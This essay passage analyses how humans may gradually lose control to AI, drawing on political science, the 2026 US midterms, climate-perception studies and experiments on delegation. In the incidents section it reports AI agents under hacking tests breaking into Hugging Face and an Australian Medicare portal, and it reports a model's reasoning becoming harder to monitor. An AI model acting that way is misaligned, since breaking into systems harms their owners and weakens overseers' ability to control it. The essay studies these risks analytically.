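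So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, which can be unfair because that person may not have known or been able to prevent it. He also rejected blaming everyone, because that lets each individual off too lightly. He thought we should ask what each person did and what they could have known.

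That is a sensible rule for judging people, but it would give citizens little to organise against here. One manager bought the software, one clerk stopped checking its answers, and many applicants were glad to get a decision in a minute instead of a month. Each is slightly responsible, but not enough to lose a job over it.

### The companies as incumbents

AI may still have an incumbent. *Why do we need social singularity* describes the seven largest American technology companies and a handful of others, such as Oracle and Palantir, as controlling leading AI research. The list is debatable, since it includes Apple and doesn't name Anthropic, but any such list would be short.

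But these companies do only part of what an incumbent does. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of an invention opening a door, which people then decide whether to walk through. A president who packs a court both opens the door and walks through it. With AI, a company makes the system available and a bank or a ministry decides to use it, so each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

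People find it easy to blame the company when it does both. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside independent reports from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

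Many people were involved, but everyone knew who they were. Blame becomes hard to place when many people decide independently, whereas here a single company had decided to run the test.

The responses were fairly quick. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI announced a broader pause after another incident in September. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, this investigation began before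 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it is weak evidence that the attack prompted regulators to act.

Little of this applies to slow delegation. An employer that lets software reject job applicants has not broken into anything. The model's developer never told the employer to stop reading applications, and the employer's competitors use software the same way. The change has no clear date, and there is no injured company to report it. An investigation that made OpenAI's agents more reliable might even speed up delegation, since employers hand more work to systems they trust.

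Government agencies do sometimes get the blame for automation. Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government used an automated comparison of tax and welfare records to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. In 2023, several years after the first complaints, a royal commission condemned the scheme and criticised ministers and senior officials by name, even though many people had been involved. But people were angry about the false debts. If the calculation had been accurate, officials would have given up just as much of their judgement to it, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

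### AI in the November 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, gave voters a chance to blame somebody for AI. Polls differ on how much AI affected the result, depending on which question pollsters asked.

About a quarter of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). About half said the same of high prices. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Cato is sceptical of AI regulation, so it has reason to play the issue down, but it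 also reports that 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

Norm-breaking mattered to far more voters. About three in ten said the state of democracy was the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The New York Times poll asked a different question, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between three in ten and less than one in a hundred is very large. The Los Angeles Times reports that voters who focused on democracy overwhelmingly backed Democrats. Many of them may have been punishing a president they would have voted against anyway, which Svolik would say takes little sacrifice.

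Voters did object loudly to data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by a group of survey researchers, reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit them passed, though NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio alone. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry.

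A data centre has an owner, an address and a planning application, so residents can tell what they are opposing and when to turn up. They can also assume that their neighbours have noticed. Together, these give them the kind of clear line Weingast had in mind. But blocking a data centre doesn't return any decisions to people, because the bank's model will run just as well from a building in another state, or in Malaysia, where Google has announced a $15 billion expansion.

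Party loyalty limited even this backlash. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. They behaved much like the partisans in Svolik's experiments.

### Whether any candidate paid

Some Republicans probably lost votes over AI, but it is hard to show that any lost a seat over it. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line stances on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, say voters' unease about data centres helped Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio defeat Republican incumbents.

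The survey provides somewhat better evidence. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote Democratic for the House and 25% Republican, and opposition still predicted a Democratic vote after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show which caused which. Someone who has turned against Trump may also turn against the things he promotes, and he promoted data centres enthusiastically.

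Democrats also attacked opponents for taking the industry's money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and many of these advertisements were about household costs or corruption rather than AI. One attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, over support from an AI super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

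Buckhout lost, as did Aaron Flint in Montana and Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

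By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future, the main network against stricter AI regulation, won seats in Congress. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, won 10 of 17. These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its money, and Republicans lost all over the country in a year of high prices, regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

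The clearest case of a candidate being punished for a position on AI involves a supporter of regulation. Alex Bores wrote New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in June. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. The industry set out to punish him, but nothing suggests that voters in Manhattan wanted less regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote an AI law in California, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote one in Colorado, both won seats in the House.

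Defeating Bores also hurt the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Politicians seem to have decided that siding with the industry is risky, and they may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

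The same election produced good evidence that voters can blame one person for what many people did. Millions of sellers set prices, and each raises them a little, but about two-thirds of voters said that Trump's own policies had fuelled inflation. His attempt to blame Joe Biden did not persuade them. Thompson might call this too crude, but it avoids the problem of many hands, because voters hold whoever is in office responsible for the total increase without working out each seller's share.

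Voters could treat AI in the same way. Trump has refused to write stricter federal oversight into law, and about six in ten voters in the AP poll expect AI to do society more harm than good. Voters will find it harder to know whom to blame once Democrats control Congress. A bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and a president who won't veto it, so each party can say the other blocked it. Voters would also have to notice the loss of control as directly as they notice their grocery bills. Consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year before the election, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for how many of AI's decisions people can still overrule.

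## Whether the loss would be seen

People can fail to stop a loss of control because nobody detects it, because experts detect it but the public doesn't, or because the public sees it and doesn't mind enough to act. Better measurement would help if nobody detects the loss, and warnings that people believe would help if only experts do. More information will change little if the public already sees the loss and tolerates it.

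Svolik thinks voters mostly see democratic backsliding and tolerate it. But the years of open criticism he cites show only that voters could have known about it. His experiments can't measure how many did know, because respondents read about the violation just before they chose a candidate.

In Bor and Mazepus's experiments, politicians' excuses persuaded few people, even when the politicians claimed that a law reflected the will of the majority. But every version of the American news story also quoted an opposing senator and a non-partisan group condemning the law, and real voters may hear the excuse without the criticism.

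### An autocrat who looks like a reformer

Voters may also see exactly what a government does without knowing why. If it asks for the power to replace judges, it may want to pass a policy that the courts keep blocking, or it may want to get rid of independent courts. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this uncertainty, and *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out an earlier version of the model.

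1. The incumbent is either a "closet autocrat", with probability $\alpha$, or an "ideologue" who only wants an extreme policy. Voters don't know which.
2. He proposes a reform of size $\rho$, between 0 and 1, that loosens the limits on his power.
3. Voters see $\rho$ and decide whether to keep him. If they don't, a challenger takes over and policy stays at 0.
4. If he stays, he moves policy as far as the reform allows, which is to $\rho$. Both types do this.

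Voters want some change, so their favourite policy is $\beta$, somewhere above 0. They lose the square of the distance between $\beta$ and the actual policy, and they lose a further $\rho^2$ if the man they kept is an autocrat. On average, keeping him gives them

$$-(\rho - \beta)^2 - \alpha\rho^2$$

and replacing him gives them $-\beta^2$. They therefore keep him as long as

$$\rho \le \frac{2\beta}{1+\alpha}$$

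In an invented example with $\beta = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a reform of 0.6, replacing the incumbent gives voters a payoff of −0.16. Keeping an ideologue gives them −0.04 and keeping an autocrat gives them −0.40. When they don't know the incumbent's type, keeping him gives −0.112 on average, so they keep him. One time in five he turns out to be an autocrat, and they wish they had voted him out.

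An autocrat who understands this asks for the most that voters will accept, which in this example is a reform of about 0.67. If an ideologue asks for the same, voters can't use the size of the request to tell which of them is asking.

Nobody in this model excuses an autocrat they have recognised. Caring more about democracy may not protect voters from one they haven't. Suppose they count the damage an autocrat does ten times as heavily, which changes the limit to $2\beta/(1+10\alpha)$. If they still think one incumbent in five is an autocrat, they now accept a reform of only 0.27. But if they think it is one in a hundred, they accept 0.73, which is more than voters who cared a tenth as much but suspected one in five would accept. Their concern for democracy affects the decision only in proportion to their suspicion. Suspicion can also make them reject a policy they want, since a limit of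 0.27 rules out their preferred policy of 0.4.

Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supported the model. Their finding is compatible with Svolik's account, because some voters can be fooled while others make excuses. But it means that re-electing an incumbent who turns out to be an autocrat is weak evidence that people tolerated him.

The same calculation applies to AI, even though no autocrat is involved. Let $\rho$ be how much of its work a benefits agency hands to software, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that it won't be able to take the work back. People who think $\alpha$ is small will accept a large $\rho$, however much they value control. Voters can at least study a politician's past for signs of what he wants, whereas an agency may not find out that it can't take the work back until it tries.

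Luo and Przeworski (2019), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, start from the similar puzzle of why people don't react in time to small steps that lead to catastrophe. But the citizens in their model aren't deceived. If the incumbent is very appealing, citizens knowingly let him erode democracy. If they prefer any challenger to him, he can stay in office only by backsliding, which he does against their will. According to Grillo and colleagues, citizens in this model value democracy only because it lets them replace bad leaders with better ones. A citizen who expects no better leader has little reason to protect her power to choose one. People might reason the same way about software that does a job much better than any official they could appoint.

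### Warnings that people discount

Most voters learn about backsliding from journalists, courts or opposition politicians, so they have to decide whether to believe them. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Miller in which the public can't see whether the incumbent is subverting democracy, but the opposition receives an imperfect signal and can then raise the alarm. The opposition gains office if the public overthrows the incumbent, so it is tempted to raise false alarms. A public that is quicker to defend democracy can therefore make democracy less stable, because it rewards false alarms, and an incumbent who expects to face them whatever he does has less to lose by grabbing power.

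*When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer 2026) explains Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo's finding that even honest critics can damage their own credibility. Suppose, as an illustration, that voters think a critic is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise malicious, and that a malicious critic attacks whatever the government does. If an honest critic speaks up in half of all doubtful cases, a third of the criticism voters hear is malicious. If honest critics instead try to protect their reputation by speaking up only when the evidence is very strong, in a tenth of cases, the malicious share rises to 71%, and voters have more reason to dismiss what they hear. Gulotty and Luo call this the "fake news effect".

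Warnings about AI have the same problem. People who warn that humans are losing control of AI often work for a company that sells it, a competitor that wants it regulated, or a group that raises money to campaign against it. Some of them are surely right, but a listener can't easily tell a sincere warning from an advertisement for how powerful a product is.

Experts may also disagree with one another. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that judges, journalists, civic groups and other defenders of democracy are prepared for obvious threats such as violent takeovers, but find it harder to interpret threats that look legal and democratic. A rule that lets software approve routine applications looks at least as harmless as a new procedure for appointing judges.

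### What voters punish

If voters tolerate the backsliding they see, making it more visible shouldn't hurt an incumbent much. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was eroding democracy, or that incumbent's party, sought another term. Incumbents lost 30 of these elections, 22 of the 54 in countries that were still democracies and 8 of the 51 in autocracies.

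Hern and Jacob found that incumbents were more likely to lose when their attacks on democracy were visible, while the number of institutions under attack made no consistent difference. Hern similarly found that in African elections since 1990, voters removed such incumbents only when the erosion was visible.

Hern and Jacob classify a government's acts as visible if it arrests opponents without cause, shuts down newspapers or removes term limits, and as subtle if it packs a court, redraws electoral districts to its advantage or makes it harder to register a party. Many of the visible acts are more brutal, so voters may be punishing the brutality. The researchers also decided which acts ordinary people would recognise, rather than asking them. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters see all such acts and excuse them.

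Delegating decisions to AI would nearly always count as subtle, because it happens through procurement contracts, software updates and changes to office procedure. If Hern and Jacob are right, a government could delegate a great deal this way and lose few votes.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People can also fail to notice a gradual change in plain view because they keep revising their idea of what is normal. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with the weather. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, among 2.18 billion posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared these counts with how far the temperature was from that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990, and with how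 unusual the temperature had been over the previous fifteen years.

Unusual cold in an already cold week made people tweet more about the weather, but this effect disappeared after more than five years of such cold. Comments about unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

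Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on the temperatures but hadn't adapted to them, so their silence was poor evidence that they no longer minded.

A moving baseline can hide a large change. If a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather five years before, they notice a difference of only 0.25°C, even after eighty years, when the town is 4°C warmer. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections, the average year in this century felt only slightly warmer than expected, and about a quarter of years felt cooler.

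The same calculation applies to delegation. If the share of an agency's cases decided by software rises by three percentage points a year, someone who compares the present with five years ago sees a rise of fifteen points, whether software now decides 20% of cases or 95%.

But people can feel hot weather, whereas an applicant who is refused a loan by letter may have no idea whether a person or a model made the decision. She has no earlier experience to compare it with, so she may miss even a sudden change. There is also no reason to expect her mood to get worse, since the letter probably came sooner than it used to. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud expects something similar in politics, where politicians who use AI advisers may at first seem to represent people better. However, tweets only show what people find worth mentioning, and someone can notice a change without telling anyone.

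### Making a slow trend noticeable

How a trend is presented also affects how serious people think it is. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about Townsville, an invented town known for its cold winters and for skating on the lake. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. Liu and colleagues paired each freeze graph with a temperature graph that had an equally strong trend.

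On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, while people who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. The result held in a repeat of the experiment, in a version with a trend line on the temperature graph, and in another with real records.

In a second experiment, with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the freeze data thought it contained a sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither contained one, because Liu and colleagues had generated both kinds of data with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact higher. A statistical model for detecting sudden changes made the same mistake. Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so a slow rise is hard to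 see. But a lake either freezes or doesn't, so several winters in a row without ice look like a sudden change.

For AI, this suggests reporting yes-or-no facts. "Last year, no one at this office overturned a single decision by the software" would probably worry people more than a fall in the average rate of overturned decisions from 2.1% to 1.8%. But the method works partly by making people see a sudden change that never happened. They may look for whoever caused it that year, when the change had been going on for decades. Liu's participants also saw eighty years of data in one sitting, and hardly anyone has such a long record of a bank's or ministry's decisions.

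Dramatic events are easier to notice, but people may not connect them to the trend. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyses 1,605 survey responses about how 2022 compared with earlier years. People who had lived through more record-breaking days thought the daytime heat had been worse, but only by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale for each extra record day. The records had no clear effect on belief in climate change. A serious AI incident might similarly make people more worried about hacking without making them notice the decisions they had already handed over to AI.

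### Incidents and delegation

Even incidents can take months to be reported. In June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government didn't receive a report until September. In between, officials had no reason to check their systems for damage. By comparison, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems within days.

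This loss of control was still relatively easy to detect, because access to a portal usually leaves a record, and journalists can report it in a sentence once the facts are out. Slow delegation involves no single event to record or report. If a thousand welfare offices each let software settle slightly more claims this year than last, no office has anything to disclose, and the change appears only if someone adds up the figures.

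The obvious figures can also mislead. Suppose that two banks each have staff who review every loan decision their software makes, and that both overrule it in about 1% of cases. At the first bank, the software is wrong 1.1% of the time and the staff catch nine mistakes in ten. At the second, it is wrong 5% of the time and they catch one in five. People have much more control at the first bank, but both can truthfully report that a human reviews every loan and overrules the software 1% of the time. To tell them apart, someone would have to slip files with known mistakes into the pile and count how many the staff catch. (The banks are invented, and the second one might not know that it has a problem.)

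### What the developers and their evaluators can see

The people who study AI most closely have trouble measuring it too. METR estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon, for example, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so the true figure could be 17 hours or 70. With these tasks, METR can still tell that a model is highly capable, but it can't reliably tell whether later models are more capable.

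A very capable system can be easy to direct and switch off, so a long time horizon doesn't mean people have lost control. But a manager who doesn't know what a system can do has to guess which decisions are safe to delegate to it. Longer tasks are also harder to check. Someone can read an hour's work in a few minutes, but reviewing a month's work properly might take a week.

One way to check an AI system is to read the reasoning it writes out while it works, which may reveal that it is about to do something its users would forbid. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, became harder to monitor. If this continues, even OpenAI could miss a problem it would once have caught, and so be unable to warn the public. It matters a good deal that OpenAI noticed and reported the change, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it themselves.

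Anthropic came closer to measuring delegation in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. A rise of 25 points in six months would stand out against the kind of baseline that Moore and colleagues found. If AI takes over work this quickly elsewhere, people may notice it more easily than they notice a warming climate, because slow changes are easier to overlook. They would also have less time to respond.

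Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If the ratings are too high by the same proportion every month, the level is wrong but the growth is real. If newer models give higher ratings than older ones for the same work, some of the apparent growth comes from the change in models. Outside reviewers could check this by rating a sample of the same work. They would also need to look at the supervision, because the 26% figure doesn't distinguish a person who supervises Claude closely, and may have kept nearly all of her control, from one who approves whatever it proposes and has kept very little.

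### An index of human influence

A few researchers want to measure the loss directly. One project discussed in Duvenaud's interview with Wiblin, a Gradual Disempowerment Index, would define human agency in measurable terms and track how much of it people are losing. Duvenaud says this field of research is still in its "beta" stage.

Any such index has to combine different kinds of control, and the result can depend on how it combines them. Suppose an index scores a country's public offices from 0 to 1 on whether people can direct their AI systems, check them, and reverse what they do. Officials can still give the systems any instruction they like (1.0), and reviewers catch most mistakes (0.8), but only one office in ten could go back to doing the work by hand (0.1). Averaging the scores gives 0.63, which looks like a moderate decline, but multiplying them, on the grounds that each kind of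 control is worth little without the others, gives a disastrous 0.08. Companies and their critics would prefer different formulas.

A yes-or-no test might be more useful than a single number. Every public office could switch off its software for a week each year and report whether it could still do its work. The result would be as clear as whether Townsville's lake froze, and residents would understand it if their own office failed. The test would also show, before the need was urgent, whether an agency could take its work back, which people in the earlier example had to guess. People who needed a permit that week would dislike the test. Offices might also pass by hiring temporary staff for the week, as schools sometimes prepare for an inspection, even if they couldn't manage for a month.

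Better measurement helps only people who can act on it. Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight and voters to grow frustrated as competition prevents each government from delivering it. Those voters would have noticed the loss and would mind it very much. He compares them to countries that could see a world war coming but failed to coordinate to stop it.

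## How much control people give up for convenience

People can notice that they are losing control over AI and still let it happen, because staying in control takes time and effort. Economists, unlike pollsters, have run experiments in which people give something up. Most of these experiments involve privacy, social media and small bets.

### Pizza, wallets and cookies

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) used the launch of a digital wallet among thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study what people will give up privacy for. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy, and students who had said they valued privacy gave up addresses too.

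Students also had to choose a wallet. The researchers shuffled the order of the options, and the order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated views on privacy. Telling students more about the privacy trade-offs didn't make them follow those views more closely.

A pizza is a very small reward, but an email address is also a small thing to give away, and these addresses belonged to the students' friends, who got the unwanted email. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what people would accept for themselves. It is a better guide to delegation that saves one person time but weakens a shared institution, because that harm also falls mostly on others.

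Privacy choices on the web are just as sensitive to small amounts of effort. *Designing Consent* describes a field experiment that randomly varied the banners asking visitors to accept cookies, the small files that let websites track them. When the banner had no manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When an option took extra clicks to reach, people shifted towards options that didn't, and many closed the banner without choosing anything. The extra clicks probably changed people's choices without changing their views on tracking.

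But they may not have known what they were giving up. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an online field experiment and attributes such behaviour to uncertainty about risk rather than indifference. Suppose that revealing an address has somewhere between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 20 chance of causing $500 of trouble. The expected cost is then anywhere from $0.50 to $25. A student who takes a $10 pizza may place little value on her privacy, or she may have guessed that the risk was low.

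This is compatible with Athey's finding that more information didn't help, because a student can read what a wallet records and still not know how likely it is to hurt her. People deciding whether to delegate to AI have the same difficulty. A manager can read which files a system may open without learning how likely her staff are to forget how to do the work.

### Paying for everyone to quit

Social media gives a better measure of how hard it is for people to give up a product they wish didn't exist. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). Each student in effect named the smallest payment she would accept, and the researchers then drew an offer at random. If the offer was higher than her figure, she would deactivate her account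 and receive the amount offered. Because her figure didn't change that amount, exaggerating could only lose her a deal she wanted.

The researchers then repeated the question for a campus where all the other participants had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate together. The averages for existing users were as follows.

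| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others have offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows look contradictory, but they use different starting points. Let $u_0$ be how well off a student is when she is the only one without the app, counting a world where nobody has it as zero. The payment she wants for quitting alone is the app's value to her compared with that world, minus $u_0$. For the average TikTok user,

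$$55 = -24 - u_0$$

so $u_0$ is −79. With TikTok she is $24 worse off than if nobody had it, and without it she would be $79 worse off. She stays because staying is $55 better than being left out, and that $55 contains no net enjoyment at all. The same arithmetic for Instagram gives −53.

People who didn't use the platforms were worse off too. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay to have it switched off across their campus. Asked why they kept using a platform they wanted switched off, 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users said the main reason was fear of missing out.

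These dollar figures are rough. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at a university joined, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. The answers also vary with the question. 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, fewer would pay (46%) than said they would prefer a world without it (57%).

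A comparison with map apps helps rule out the possibility that students were just expressing a general dislike of technology. Bursztyn and colleagues report that users place a large positive value on the existence of map apps, and that only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them.

Some uses of AI are probably like maps, and others are like TikTok. A traveller who uses AI to translate a menu is unaffected by whether other people do the same. But a job applicant who writes her own letters is at a disadvantage if her competitors use AI to send out fifty a day. She would want a large sum to give up the software, and most of it might be to compensate her for being the only applicant without it. Hila's model of delegation predicts this kind of lock-in.

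Phone maps are a less reassuring precedent than they seem, though. Someone who has followed a phone's directions for ten years may no longer be able to find her way across town without one, and hardly anyone seems to want to go back to navigating without a phone. People can give up an ability for convenience and remain happy with the choice, even if it leaves them unable to get around when the phone dies.

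### Paying to stay in charge

In other experiments, people have given up money to keep control. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), *The Control Premium*, participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also estimated how likely they and their partner were to get it right. Based on these estimates, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings to stay in control.

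Ordinary overconfidence can't explain this, because the 56.4% figure already accounts for people's own beliefs. If a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly and her partner has a 66% chance, but she still bets on herself, she knowingly gives up about 9% of her expected winnings because she prefers to answer for herself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the same preference less directly. A participant could make a decision herself or leave it to someone else, and she stated how hard the other person would have to work before she would hand it over. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes, so the researchers later asked her to price the two lotteries with no decision attached. If she cared only about the money, she would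 price them equally. If she priced the delegation lottery higher, the difference showed how much she valued holding the decision. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond the money they brought in.

Ferreira also found the preference in France and Japan, and in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* examined whether it came from a desire for independence from others, power, or self-reliance. Only self-reliance mattered significantly. This matters for AI because software would satisfy someone who just wanted to be free of other people, perhaps better than a human assistant would, but not someone who wanted to rely on herself.

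A premium of 8% to 15% slows delegation but doesn't stop it. Suppose software replaces the partner in the quiz. A participant who is right 60% of the time may well keep the question if the software is right 66% of the time. If a later version is right 90% of the time, keeping the question costs her a third of her expected winnings, far more than the average participant gave up.

These experiments may also measure control where people enjoy it most. A person who would pay to keep control of a fun task, such as answering quiz questions, might pay to hand off a tedious one, such as checking dozens of invoices.

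### A small amount of control

People may also be satisfied with very little control. They often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants made forecasts for money and could use either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they did better as a result.

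People preferred algorithms whose forecasts they could modify, even when Dietvorst and colleagues severely restricted the changes. The size of the changes allowed made little difference, so the researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than greater control.

That is a problem for the formula used earlier to predict when people delegate, in which the penalty $\delta M$ rises steadily with the control a person loses. Suppose $\delta = 1$ and a tool offers someone a benefit of 0.4. Under the formula, she refuses the tool if it takes 90% of her control, since the penalty is 0.9, or if it takes all of it. But suppose instead that she minds having no say at all, with a penalty of 0.5, and that losing any less control carries almost no penalty. She still refuses the tool that takes all her control, but she accepts the one that takes 90%.

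If many people are like this, they will give up most of their control easily but hold on to the last piece. That piece may be worth having. Someone who can adjust a forecast only slightly can do little damage with a bad hunch, and the participants benefited from the arrangement. But an official who can adjust a benefit payment by up to 5% cannot help an applicant whom the software has wrongly refused any payment. A supplier who wanted reluctant staff to accept the software would have good reason to give them the 5%.

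The result may not carry over to current AI systems. Anyone can change a forecast of 62 to 65 because it feels better, but to make a sensible small change to a program of ten thousand lines, people first have to understand it, and they may have delegated it to avoid that work.

### What people do with AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is about people using Claude Code, a system that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Claude Code normally asks for permission before actions such as changing a file, but users can have every action approved automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

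Switching off approval looks like giving up control for convenience, and interrupting more often looks like the opposite, but the two can easily go together. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they switch approval off, they have to step in while the work is under way. The figures don't prove that experience itself changed anyone's behaviour, because experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. For instance, people who never trusted the system would have stopped using it.

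Approving less often can improve control, depending on what a person does with the attention she saves. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, and four of them are harmful. A programmer who approves every action spends about five seconds on each, or about seventeen minutes in total. By the fiftieth request she is clicking without reading, and she catches one of the four harmful actions.

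Suppose she tells the agent to ask only before it deletes anything or sends anything outside the company. It asks ten times, and she reads each request carefully and catches two harmful actions. She spends the rest of her seventeen minutes checking the finished work, where she finds a third in time to undo it. Her approvals have fallen by 95%, and she catches three times as many mistakes. If she skips checking the finished work, she catches two, and if she never sets the rule and approves everything automatically, she catches none.

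In the lunch case, the share of automatically approved sessions is the same whether or not anyone could have repaired the damage afterwards, so it can't show how much control people gave up. Interrupting an agent works only if a person notices the problem early enough. Stopping it one second after it has emailed a customer list to a stranger is too late to prevent the leak. Approval in advance is worth the inconvenience for irreversible actions like that one, but for few others.

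*Designing Consent* similarly estimates that people would gain more from setting their cookie preference once in the browser than from better-designed banners, because they would no longer have to answer the same question on every site. A standing rule for an AI agent has the same advantage, but it adds the risk that people forget what they set. A rule that was sensible when the agent could only edit text files may be reckless two versions later, when the agent can also make payments.

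### When the employer decides

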